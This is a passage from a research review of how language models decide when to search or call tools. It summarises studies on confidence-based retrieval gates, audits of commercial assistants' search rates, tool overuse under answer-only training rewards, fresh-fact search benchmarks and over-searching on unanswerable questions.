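A signal that detects knowledge gaps better than chance may still not be worth using. It may let a system read fewer passages than always retrieving five, but a random rule may reduce the number just as much. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, therefore compared confidence-based retrieval with the best simple policy under the same limit on passages per question. Under a simple policy, the system reads either the same number of passages for every question, or one number for a random share of the questions and another for the rest.

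The experiments used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, in seven settings of about 2,000 questions each. The model first answered without passages. Its confidence was the log-probability of that answer divided by the answer's length, and the system used this score to choose between zero, one and five passages. In four settings, the passages came from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. In the other three, they came from "pools", small collections that accompanied each question and usually contained the answer.

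A gate is a rule that sends some set *S* of the questions to retrieval. Let *D*(*q*) be +1 if retrieval turns a wrong answer to question *q* into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it changes nothing. The gate's lead over a random rule that retrieves equally often is then

$$\text{Acc}(\text{gate}) - \text{Acc}(\text{random}) = \operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbf{1}[q \in S],\; D(q)\big)$$

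A gate is useful only to the extent that the questions it selects gain more from retrieval than the average question does. Because *D* is search utility, the gate's signal has to predict both what the model doesn't know and how the search will affect its answer.

When the limit was an average of half a passage per question, the confidence gate led in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points. Some questions had to be answered without a passage, and confidence helped choose which ones. At limits of one passage or more, the lead in the pools shrank to at most 1.1 points. It remained substantial in two of the four Wikipedia settings and was largest for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, at 5.1 points with a limit of two passages.

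Dong and colleagues explain the difference with a bound. If there is no limit on retrieval, deciding question by question can beat the better of always retrieving and never retrieving by at most the smaller of two rates, how often retrieval corrects a wrong answer and how often it makes a correct answer wrong. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, five pool passages corrected 33.7% of answers and made 3.7% wrong, so a perfect gate could gain only 3.7 points over always retrieving. With Wikipedia the rates were 14.7% and 13.2%, so it could gain 13.2 points. The larger model did better on TriviaQA with no passages (68.2%) than with five from Wikipedia (61.6%).

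A model's confidence helped predict whether it should retrieve at all. Among questions where the first passage changed the result, low confidence separated answers the passage corrected from those it made wrong with a ROC-AUC of 0.63 to 0.74. For the step from one passage to five, the ROC-AUC was 0.44 to 0.58, close to chance. Whether one passage is enough depends on what the retriever found and where it ranked the answer, and a model's doubt about its own answer is a poor guide to both.

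The signal also takes time to obtain, because the model has to answer every question once before the system can choose. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, this took 107 milliseconds, while retrieving and reading one Wikipedia passage took 132. A gate that chooses between zero and one passage must therefore skip about 81% of searches before it saves any time. When Dong and colleagues compared policies at equal running time, the lead of 5.1 points fell to 4.4, but the confidence gate lost in all three pool settings. It kept a gain in three Wikipedia settings, where it skipped most searches. In one of these, the 32-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions, most of the gain came from lenient marking that accepted long answers. Confidence is a usable sign of a knowledge gap in these models, but acting on it is worthwhile mainly where searches often do harm or are scarce.

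### Which triggers depend on the model's knowledge

If a model learned one new fact and nothing else about it changed, a retrieval trigger that responds to the model's knowledge should fire less often on questions about that fact. None of these papers reports such a test, so the answers below are inferred from how each method works.

| Method | What triggers retrieval | Would the trigger change if only the model's knowledge changed? |
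|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG | Probability of the yes token, learned from GPT-4's judgments of texts | Not by design, since the training labels would be the same; internal signs of ignorance might still have some influence |
| SMART | A judgment at each step, learned from GPT-4o's labels | Not by design, for the same reason |
| Question features, as in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* | Popularity of the subject, type of question and similar features | No, unless developers refit the rule |
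| Adaptive-RAG | A separate classifier's sorting of questions by complexity | No, unless developers retrain the classifier |
| FLARE, DRAGIN, entropy, the confidence gate of Dong and colleagues | Low probability or high entropy in the model's answer | Yes, if the new fact makes the model more certain; no, if it replaces one confident answer with another |
| Similarity of sampled answers, Rowen | Disagreement between answers | Yes, if the answers become more consistent; no, if they already agreed on a false one |
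| SeaKR | Uncertainty in the model's internal states | Probably, but the signal was weak on multi-hop questions |
| Yes-or-no prompt, as in *RetrievalQA* | The model's own report that it needs to retrieve | Only if the report depends on the knowledge and not just on the kind of question |
| AdaSearch | A written judgment, learned from the model's own failures | Yes, if developers repeat the training with new labels; otherwise only if the judgment relies on an internal cue |

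## Do models search less when they already know the answer?

When a chat assistant is free to decide when to call a search tool, researchers have no threshold or retrieval token to inspect. They can still compare how often it searches on questions it can answer from memory and on questions it can't. Pathirage and Srijomkwan did this with five commercial products in the audit that the arms treaty and gold price questions come from.

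### An audit with 400 questions

The questions come from news articles dated 17 and 18 November 2025, after the products' training cut-offs as far as Pathirage and Srijomkwan could tell. GPT-4o-mini wrote 200 "outside-knowledge" questions, each about one fact from an article. It also wrote 200 "inside-knowledge" quiz questions whose answers do not change over time, given only a theme of one or two words for each. Every question offered four answers and a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer".

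Each product was tested on the questions twice, once with its developer's own search tool, which it could use or ignore, and once without it. Without the tool, all five got at least 98.5% of the inside-knowledge questions right, so searching could barely improve their accuracy. They got only 19 to 39% of the outside-knowledge questions right, largely because they declined to answer 43 to 77% of them. The table shows how often four of the products searched when they had the tool. Its last two columns divide the outside-knowledge questions by whether they explicitly referred to recent time.

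| Product | Inside-knowledge questions | Outside-knowledge questions | Outside, with time wording | Outside, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 34% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 64% | 62% | 66% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is missing because the audit's code recorded a search whenever Gemini returned any response. Pathirage and Srijomkwan did not check the other four search indicators against raw responses either, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku looks doubtful. Of Haiku's 124 apparent searches on outside-knowledge questions, 79 ended with the model declining to answer. In 31 of those cases, its stated reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date, so the search results may never have reached the final answer.

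GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast come close to the pattern a user would want. Mistral Small does not, although it answered correctly in 38 of the 39 cases where it searched. On the 152 outside-knowledge questions where it did not search, it declined 90, answered 42 correctly and got 20 wrong. It declined 47% of all outside-knowledge questions without searching, close to the 43% it declined when it had no tool, so having the tool changed little for most of them. Pathirage and Srijomkwan suggest that Mistral may detect a gap without acting on it, a mismatch that Cheng and colleagues study in small open models, or that it may simply tend to decline. But a general tendency to decline would also show up on the inside-knowledge questions, and Mistral declined almost none of those when it had no tool.

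The audit's main score hides this pattern. For the outside-knowledge questions, it is

$$\text{NAS} = \frac{\text{aware} - \text{unaware}}{\text{all outside-knowledge questions}}$$

A response counts as aware if the product searched and answered correctly. It counts as unaware if the product did not search, unless it gave the right answer for a sound reason. GPT-5 mini scored 0.72, Grok 0.73 and Mistral −0.51, but the formula counts Mistral's 90 refusals the same as its 20 wrong answers. A companion score for the inside-knowledge questions is even less useful because it depends on another model's unchecked ratings of the products' reasons. GPT-5 mini scored 0.79 with those ratings and 0.98 without them. The plain search rates are easier to interpret than either score.

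### How much the wording explains

Pathirage and Srijomkwan counted a question as having a time cue if it included a year from 2024 to 2029, "November", "recent", "latest", "current", "this week" or "today". By that rule, 117 of the 200 outside-knowledge questions had a cue, compared with one inside-knowledge question.

Time cues are only part of what triggers searches in GPT-5 mini and Grok. On outside-knowledge questions without a time cue, they searched 82% and 77% of the time, compared with 1% on textbook questions. The cues also have some effect, since the rates with a cue were 98% and 99%. Mistral's selectivity comes almost entirely from the cues. Without one, it searched on 2% of the news questions and none of the textbook questions.

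Part of the effect may come from the instructions. Mistral and Grok were instructed to search only for "current, real-time information" or for obscure facts outside their knowledge, so they could have been following this instruction when the word "current" prompted a search. A coding error left the instruction out for GPT-5 mini, which also searched more often when there was a time cue. The effect therefore doesn't require the instruction, though the instruction may have strengthened it in the other two models.

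The two sets of questions differ in much more than dates, so the high rates on uncued questions don't prove self-knowledge. Pathirage and Srijomkwan drew up their cue list after seeing the results and call it crude. It would miss "yesterday" or "October". The news questions also often name specific companies and exact sums, and a few refer to "the article" without naming it, while GPT-4o-mini was instructed to keep the textbook questions timeless. A person who knew nothing about a model's training could probably sort most of the 400 questions correctly by their style.

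A calculation from the published figures suggests that whether GPT-5 mini searches depends more on the kind of question than on whether it can answer it. Without the tool, GPT-5 mini answered 101 of the 200 outside-knowledge questions and got about 73 right. With the tool, it searched on 183 of the 200. Even if all 17 questions it didn't search on were among those 73, it searched on at least 56 that it had answered correctly without the tool. These searches were still reasonable, because more than a quarter of its unaided answers to outside-knowledge questions were wrong, and it probably inferred many of the right ones from the options. In one question, about the day on which a company's shares reached their highest price of the past year, the right answer was the latest date offered.

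The audit has other weaknesses, most of which its authors point out. Some answer keys are wrong, each product answered each question only once per condition, and the products use different search engines. All five models date from 2024 or 2025. The results are good evidence that two products distinguished last week's news from textbook facts, but they don't show how those products would treat a textbook fact that the model didn't know.

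### Models released in 2026

Amani and colleagues tested newer models, released between February and May 2026, on 1,000 ordinary user requests. They counted how many prompts each model searched on, then turned search off and had the models answer those prompts again. Another language model graded the answers for factuality on a scale up to 5.

| Model | Prompts searched | Searched prompts, search turned off | Searched prompts, with search | Prompts the model chose not to search |
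|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 | 4.36 |

The third and fifth columns are the most relevant to gap-sensitivity because both show the quality of answers from memory. From memory, all four models scored 0.95 to 1.35 points lower on the prompts they had chosen to search than on the others. Their searching is therefore gap-sensitive in a broad sense.

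That difference could again come from the type of request, since ChatGPT searched more often on travel prompts than on health prompts in the users' own conversations. The grades are also rough, since the grading model came within one point of human graders only 67 to 77% of the time, even on such a short scale. Random errors would largely average out over hundreds of prompts, but if the model systematically graded answers about recent events more harshly, that would exaggerate the difference.

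Weighting the table's two search-free columns by the number of prompts gives an average factuality from memory of about 3.8 for GPT-5.3-chat, 3.6 for Claude and Grok, and 3.1 for DeepSeek. GPT-5.3-chat had the best answers from memory and searched least, as one would hope, but DeepSeek had the worst and still searched on far fewer prompts than Claude or Grok. Each model seems to search on its weaker prompts, but how weak a prompt must be to trigger a search varies between models for reasons other than knowledge. Claude's threshold was so low that its 825 searches brought no overall gain in factuality, though they made its answers somewhat more complete and somewhat less relevant.

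### Tool calls that barely follow ability

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports much less favorable results. The study tested models on math problems, and the tool in its main experiments was a Python interpreter, which runs code that the model writes, so the results concern a calculating aid rather than web search. "Knowledge" here means the ability to solve a problem unaided, measured as each model's share of correct answers in 1,024 attempts at each problem without the tool. The researchers then made the tool available, ran each problem eight more times and counted the calls. The problems were 1,319 school-level word problems from GSM8K and 60 from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

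Zeng and colleagues found no consistent decline in tool calls as a model's unaided success rate rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems that it solved more than 90% of the time without help, and it often made none on problems that it solved less than 20% of the time. Zeng and colleagues call this a "knowledge epistemic illusion", meaning that the model underestimates what it knows. But the experiment did not measure the model's estimate of its own knowledge, and a model could call the tool even if its estimate were accurate.

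In a simpler comparison of 16 models, Zeng and colleagues called a problem simple for a given model if at least half of the model's eight unaided answers were right, and complex otherwise. On GSM8K, six frontier models averaged 0.53 tool calls on simple problems and 0.58 on complex ones, and six open models without special tool training averaged 0.86 and 0.93. These differences are tiny, but they were larger on the competition problems. There, the frontier models' average rose from 1.22 calls on simple problems to 1.81 on complex ones, with Gemini 3 going from 1.9 to 3.8 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 3.1 to 5.5, while the open models' average fell from 1.32 to 1.01. The claim that tool use ignores ability therefore fits small open models better than the strongest models.

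At least one row of the data also looks wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 is recorded as failing 959 of the 1,319 school problems, compared with 227 for Llama-3.2-3B, a far weaker model. Errors in answer format or marking are a more likely explanation than an inability to do school arithmetic. If so, Claude could solve many of the problems classed as complex for it, and would not need to make more calls on them.

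In a separate test, Zeng and colleagues offered models only tools that were irrelevant to the request. The best models correctly called none of them in 80% of cases on average, and the open models in 63%. Many models evidently sometimes call a tool just because it is available, which would weaken any relation between calls and knowledge.

### What happens when only the answer is rewarded

Zeng and colleagues attribute part of this overuse to reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer and nothing else. Their argument starts from the condition under which a call is worth making:

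$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{tool}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{memory}) \;>\; \frac{\lambda}{R}\,\big(C_{\text{tool}} - C_{\text{memory}}\big)$$

*R* is the reward for a right answer, *C* is the cost of each way of answering, and λ is the weight that training gives to cost. If λ is zero, the right-hand side is zero and any improvement justifies a call. A model that would be right 95% of the time alone and 96% of the time with the tool should then call it every time. Such a model would not be misjudging what it knows, so there is less need to explain the calls by misjudgment.

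To test the effect, they trained Qwen2.5 models first on demonstrations of tool use and then with the answer-only reward. During the second stage, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per competition problem. They then continued training with a reward that favored fewer calls. The model made 32 attempts at each problem. The correct attempts with the fewest calls received the full reward, and other correct attempts lost 0.05 per call. The table gives the average number of calls per problem on each test set.

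| Model and training | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 7B, reward for the answer only | 2.2 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| 7B, reward for answer and economy | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before training | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 32B, reward for the answer only | 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 32B, reward for answer and economy | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The economical reward cut calls by more than half and barely changed accuracy, which averaged about one point lower for the smaller model and slightly higher for the larger one. Many of the earlier calls were evidently unnecessary.

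The answer-only reward increased total calls to the point of overuse, but it also strengthened the relation between calls and difficulty. Before training, both models called the tool about as often on school problems as on competition problems. Afterwards, they called it far more on competition problems, and the larger model called it less on school problems than it had before. This relation may not reflect self-knowledge, because competition problems also take more steps to solve and look quite different from school problems.

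Zeng and colleagues also tried to teach the relation directly. They paired solutions to the same GSM8K problem, one with few tool calls and one with many, and trained models to prefer the one with few. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 2.5 calls to 0.5 on GSM8K, but only from 3.1 to 2.5 on AIME 2025. If training had discouraged calls regardless of the problem, one would expect similar cuts on both. But the training problems came from GSM8K, so the model may have learned to avoid the tool on problems of that type.

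### Search studies with open models

Evidence from web search and document retrieval falls between these results. *Search2Skill* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that turn search results into reusable instructions, includes a preliminary study of four Qwen3 models of 8 to 235 billion parameters on 500 difficult science questions. Each model first had to either answer the question or write an "explore" tag naming the knowledge it lacked. It then attempted the question several times in a fresh context, without seeing its earlier decision, and a question counted as failed only if every attempt was wrong. The models chose to explore 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they later failed than on the others.

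The questions behind this result are all of one broad type, so question style is a less likely explanation than it would be for a contrast between news and textbook facts. However, no search took place, and the tag records only that a model declared a need. The prompt also required models to explore if their confidence was below 90%, and by default on problems involving theorems, specialized techniques or formulas from a particular field. A model could follow the second rule by looking at the subject alone, and problems of that kind are probably harder.

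Ye and colleagues also checked whether the models could identify what they were missing. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, compared the gap each model named with the actual cause of its failure. If closing every correctly named gap led to a right answer, accuracy would rise by an average of 14.3 points. The comparison was lenient because it allowed the named gap to be broader than the cause, but it still suggests that some declarations were more specific than a general sense of difficulty.

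Their later training experiments complicate the claim that rewarding only the answer makes models overuse tools, because the model searched more when searching could bring additional rewards. With only a task reward for correct answers and valid format, Qwen3-8B searched on 57.8% of questions. This rose to 96.6% when attempts that searched could also get rewards for good queries and good reusable instructions. The full version gave these bonuses only when searching clearly helped, meaning that, across 16 attempts at the same question, those that searched were correct more often than those that did not, by at least 25 percentage points. This lowered the search rate to 65.9%, and this version also had the best accuracy.

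In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined individual steps taken by R1-Searcher and Search-R1, two search agents built on Qwen2.5-7B. They had each agent answer its own search queries from memory, given the preceding text. R1-Searcher could answer 20.2% of its queries this way and Search-R1 27.7%, and the paper classes these searches as over-searching. They also checked the steps in which the agents did not search, and found errors in 63% of R1-Searcher's and 34% of Search-R1's.

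The paper presents both results as failures to recognize the limits of knowledge, but together they show that the models search somewhat selectively. R1-Searcher was right on 37% of the steps where it skipped the search. Where it did search, it could have answered 20% of the steps without searching. For Search-R1, the figures are 66% and 28%. The comparison is imperfect, because a step without a search may draw on documents from an earlier one. But it illustrates how an agent can respond to gaps in its knowledge and still make many poor decisions about when to search.

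None of these studies tests whether changing a model's knowledge changes how often it searches. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) comes closer by comparing standard models with models whose initial training suppressed the recall of facts, using the same prompts and the same Wikipedia search tool. The standard model searched on 41% of Natural Questions, and the model with suppressed recall searched on 56%. On TriviaQA the rates were 38% and 49%, and on FEVER, a set of claims to verify, they were 34% and 47%.

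One would expect this increase if the model searched more when it knew less, but training that suppresses recall may also teach a general habit of relying on supplied evidence. Overall rates can't show whether the extra searches were for the facts the model had lost. The suppressed model also didn't search for 44% of the questions in Natural Questions, which is a lot for a model trained not to answer from memory.

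### Why the results differ

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies test distinctions of very different difficulty. The 400-question audit compares facts that nearly every model knows with facts that no model could have read. A model can separate those two groups and still be unable to tell a question it gets right 60% of the time from one it gets right 90% of the time. Zeng and colleagues cover the whole range of success rates, but for the models they plot, more than half of the problems have an unaided success rate above 90%, and some of the other groups are very small. The curve dips at one group of at most five problems, which they attribute to the group's size. Their data are therefore weakest for borderline problems, where good judgment about when to use a tool would matter most.

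The type of tool also matters, because a search can supply facts the model cannot work out, such as last week's gold price, whereas an interpreter only computes what the model could in principle work out itself. Calling an interpreter still takes little effort and may catch a mistake, so a model that is 95% sure of a long multiplication has some reason to run it anyway. The studies also measure tool use differently. The audit records whether a search occurred, whereas Zeng and colleagues count calls, and a problem that needs more steps gives the model more opportunities to make one.

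Differences in training are harder to assess. OpenAI, xAI and the other companies do not publish enough about how they trained their products to search, and Amani and colleagues showed that instructions can also change how often a model searches. The open models in the other studies often come from research projects that rewarded correct answers with little or no penalty for tool use. Comparing GPT-5 mini on news questions with a 7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic therefore changes the model, training, tool and task at once.

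Finally, the studies measure knowledge in different ways. The audit relies mainly on publication dates, Amani and colleagues on another model's grades, and Ye and colleagues on whether any of several attempts succeeds. Zeng and colleagues use 1,024 attempts, which is far more precise, but this measures how often a model succeeds, which the model cannot directly observe when it decides on a single call. A noisy measure makes any real relation between knowledge and searching look weaker, while a measure based on the type of question can make a relation appear where there is none. A better test would give a current commercial model a web search tool and ask it questions that have matching wording but a wide range of measured success rates.

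Even in such a test, a model may search on well-known questions to check an answer it already has, so a high search rate on those questions would not show that it had misjudged its knowledge.

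## Searching with an answer already in hand

In *The Web Tool Trap*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,500 requests and reported "unnecessary search rates" of 25% to 53%. They counted a search as unnecessary when the model's own knowledge was sufficient, but their short paper does not explain how they judged this. They also trained Qwen2.5-72B to search less by comparing its responses with and without tools and penalizing tool use whenever both gave the same answer. This cut the rate by about seven points, but the rule penalizes every check that confirms a correct answer.

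A model may have a good reason to search even when it already knows the answer, so such a search doesn't show that the model ignores its own knowledge when it decides to search. Suppose a model is right about some kind of fact 70% of the time, and checking on the web corrects half of its wrong answers but makes 2% of its right answers wrong. Checking every answer then raises its accuracy by 13.6 percentage points (0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.02). Yet the model was already right in 70% of cases, so an auditor who looks only at outcomes would call most of these searches unnecessary. For facts that the model gets right 99% of the time, the same checks would lower its accuracy by about 1.5 points.

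A model may also search to give the user a source, as Self-RAG does, or to check a fact that may have changed since training, such as who the mayor of Paris is.

None of this applies when a user wants only the answer to a multiplication problem. Guo and colleagues report that wording about time sometimes led models to search even for axiomatic facts. *SAAS* identifies another kind of waste, in which a model keeps searching after it has found enough evidence. This second kind reflects how the model handles search results, not whether it knew the answer at the start.

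### What search agents can answer without searching

The pilot study in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured how much search agents already know about the questions used to test them. The researchers removed all tools from six models and gave each model four attempts at every question. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that call for sustained browsing, MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% right at least once, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 20.4%. Across BrowseComp and three other benchmarks, the figures ranged from 20% to 62%.

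These figures overstate what the models know reliably. A question counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, so MiniMax's average accuracy per attempt could be as low as 11%. The prompt also told the models to make their best guess when uncertain. Under Cheng and colleagues' ten-out-of-ten rule, many of these questions could still count as knowledge gaps, so searching on them would be sensible. Some correct answers may also come from the benchmark itself. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data.

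The researchers next kept the search tool but removed every document that supported the correct answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. Across six models, the average share of questions answered correctly at least once was 26.1% without tools and 6.2% with this impaired search. MiniMax fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. They conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own hypotheses, a pattern they call intrinsic knowledge dependence.

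But a model that relied only on its memory would have kept its answer when the search found nothing. These models mostly did not keep theirs, so the search results must have strongly influenced them. Abandoning an answer is reasonable if it was a guess that is right one time in four, but not if the model reliably recalls the fact, and the experiment does not separate the two cases. The instructions also differed. The default prompt for search agents required them to cross-check information from several sources and note uncertainty, so a model that declined to answer for lack of evidence would have followed its instructions and still been marked wrong. Because this prompt required research on every request, the agents' searches reveal little about whether they would have searched without being told to.

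The researchers also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries drew on the model's own reasoning rather than on retrieved documents, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. However, such a query doesn't necessarily seek to confirm an answer the model already holds. The count also includes queries that try a new guess after the first one fails, which could explain the rise in later rounds. The agents used supporting evidence within three rounds of retrieving it less than a third of the time, which is stronger evidence that they neglect what they find.

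### A benchmark of fresh facts

To keep models from relying on memory, the researchers built LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact from the previous 90 days. They drew events from six regularly updated sources on news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. They dropped widely reported events, which a model might learn in later training, and events whose outcome could still change. Annotators then combined the facts into multi-step questions. In one question, the model must find the title of an art film about diaspora from two production companies, one of them named after a 1970s budgeting method. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

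Other workers checked that each question had a single valid answer and that no older page could replace the recent evidence. The researchers discarded a question if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes. A separate group solved 31% of the final questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, so the two sets seem about equally hard for people with a search engine.

Without tools, every model got less than 2% right. The table shows accuracy with search, averaged over four attempts.

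| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 | 1 → 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 | 3 → 3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 | 4 → 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 | 5 → 4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 | 6 → 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 | 7 → 5 |
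| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 | 8 → 9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 | 9 → 11 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 | 10 → 10 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 | 11 → 6 |

The drops are large, though somewhat smaller than the 25 to 40 points given in the paper's abstract. The rankings changed less than the paper suggests. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two benchmarks, where 1 would mean an identical order, but much of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek v3.2. Without that model, the correlation calculated from the scores in the table is 0.92.

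If scores dropped because the models could no longer rely on what they already knew, the models that knew most should have dropped furthest. The evidence for this is weak. MiniMax could answer about twice as many BrowseComp questions without tools as GLM 5.1, yet GLM 5.1 lost slightly more points. The models also ranked differently on another benchmark of recent facts, for which Wang and colleagues used AI agents to generate 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.2% of the English questions with tools and 9.0% without. On the same questions, GLM-5 beat DeepSeek-V3.2 by 16 points, but it trailed by nine on LiveBrowseComp. Wang and colleagues allowed 40 tool calls per question and LiveBrowseComp allowed 250 steps, so these limits may affect the rankings as much as search skill does.

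The length of the searches is more informative about self-knowledge. On BrowseComp, agents finished many questions after very few rounds, but they rarely did so on the fresh questions. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets the short runs as quick checks of answers the models already suspected. If that is right, the agents' knowledge affected how long they searched, even though they searched every time. However, a model that can name the right answer, such as a film, can also search for it by name and find the page at once. If it simply stops when a page fits the question, its runs will be short even if it never estimates what it knows.

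### What the queries could reveal

A query that contains the model's guess shows that the model used its knowledge to search, but not that it used any information about how reliable the guess was. A model that used such information should check a date it gets right 60% of the time more often, and more thoroughly, than one it gets right 99% of the time. Its queries should target the doubtful part of the answer, and it should look at alternatives when a result contradicts its guess. A model following a fixed routine would produce similar queries for both dates, for example by restating the user's question and then searching for whatever name comes up.

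Existing studies of search records offer only partial evidence. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of more than 14 million search requests, reports that near-duplicate queries made up about a third of the moves in one class of session, and that repeating a query mostly returned the same documents. The repetition looks routine, but it may follow failed searches, when the model still has no answer.

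*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced evidence from each query to the final answer in five search agents and found that unverified facts from the models' memory entered the answers. Failures in the search process, including this one, were strongly associated with wrong answers. Relying on memory should have done little harm if the agents had skipped checks only on facts they knew well.

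But agents do more than confirm answers they already have. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared agents on 366 questions where some retrieved the key evidence and others did not. Agents that retrieved it were right 73.8% of the time, and those that did not were right 2.2% of the time. The agents therefore rarely answered these questions from memory, though prior knowledge may have helped them write the queries that found the evidence.

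Search records can also show whether a wrong guess affects what a model finds or how it uses the results. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave models a user's false hypothesis about fictional people and events and a small set of documents to search. Compared with runs without a hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, and the share of runs in which its searches returned evidence for the right answer fell by 41 points. GLM-5's accuracy fell by 21 points, although its searches returned such evidence as often as they did without the hypothesis. Claude Opus 5 was hardly affected. A wrong guess can thus lead to a wrong answer through either one-sided queries or poor use of the results. Because the guess came from the user, the experiment does not show how these models treat their own guesses.

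### Questions that have no answer

Some questions cannot be answered by searching. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, built a benchmark of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of these are about the future or unsolved problems ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). A model should abstain on these questions. Abstaining here includes pointing out the problem or asking for clarification. The answerable questions are similar in subject and length, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to.

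Xie and colleagues ran nine models with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost 2.5 points on average, which is small given that the automatic judge disagreed with a human on 16 of 100 responses.

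One case shows how the harm can occur. When asked for the coordinates of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 replied without search that no location has ever been confirmed. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania. The problem seems to arise partly because models treat questions as answerable. When Xie and colleagues told six models that a question might have no answer, correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.5 points.

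They measure cost as tokens per correctness (TPC), where a correct response is either a right answer or an appropriate abstention:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,|S_q|\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question *q*, the model writes *g* tokens, reads *x* tokens and runs |*S*| searches. The weights reflect typical prices. When o4-mini's reasoning effort went from low to high, TPC rose from 517 to 1,492, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, and correct abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that deeper reasoning may encourage over-searching. But TPC includes reasoning tokens, so it could have risen this much without any extra searches.

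A more direct test raised the maximum number of searches o4-mini could make from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven, while correct abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3% and TPC rose from 722 to more than 9,000.

### What extra searches show about gap-sensitivity

The models also retrieved more documents for the unanswerable questions. GPT-4o-mini retrieved 2,715 for the unanswerable half of the benchmark and 1,107 for the answerable half, and the ratio was about two to one for four other models. An unanswerable question is a knowledge gap by the definition used so far, so this searching is sensitive to gaps even though much of it is over-searching. A model that responded only to its own uncertainty would behave the same way.

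The models may instead have searched again because the first results did not help. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisier collection of web pages, TPC rose 3.6-fold, which they attribute to additional searches. The models and questions were the same, so differences in knowledge cannot explain the increase.

Xie and colleagues also estimated how many searches were unnecessary. For each correct response from six models, they found the smallest number of searches after which the model would have responded correctly. The models averaged 0.62 searches per correct response, when 0.36 would have been enough. But this method counts a search as unnecessary even if the model would have been right only by a lucky guess without it, so the excess includes sensible checks of answers the model was unsure of.

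Testing whether a model searches according to its knowledge gaps requires comparing how often it searches on questions it can answer with how often it searches on questions it cannot. A count of unnecessary searches gives at most the first rate. A model that searches on 60% of the questions it can answer and 95% of those it cannot searches more than it needs to, but it still responds to its gaps. If it searches on 95% of both, its decision to search does not depend on whether it knows the answer, although its choice of queries or when it stops searching still might.

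## Whether models represent their gaps, and whether the search follows

A model that answers wrongly without searching may have had no internal sign that it lacked the answer, or it may have had one and still not searched. Search rates look the same in both cases. Pathirage and Srijomkwan raised the second possibility for Mistral Small but could examine only its output. Researchers can also examine the numbers that an open model computes before it writes anything.

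### What a linear probe can show

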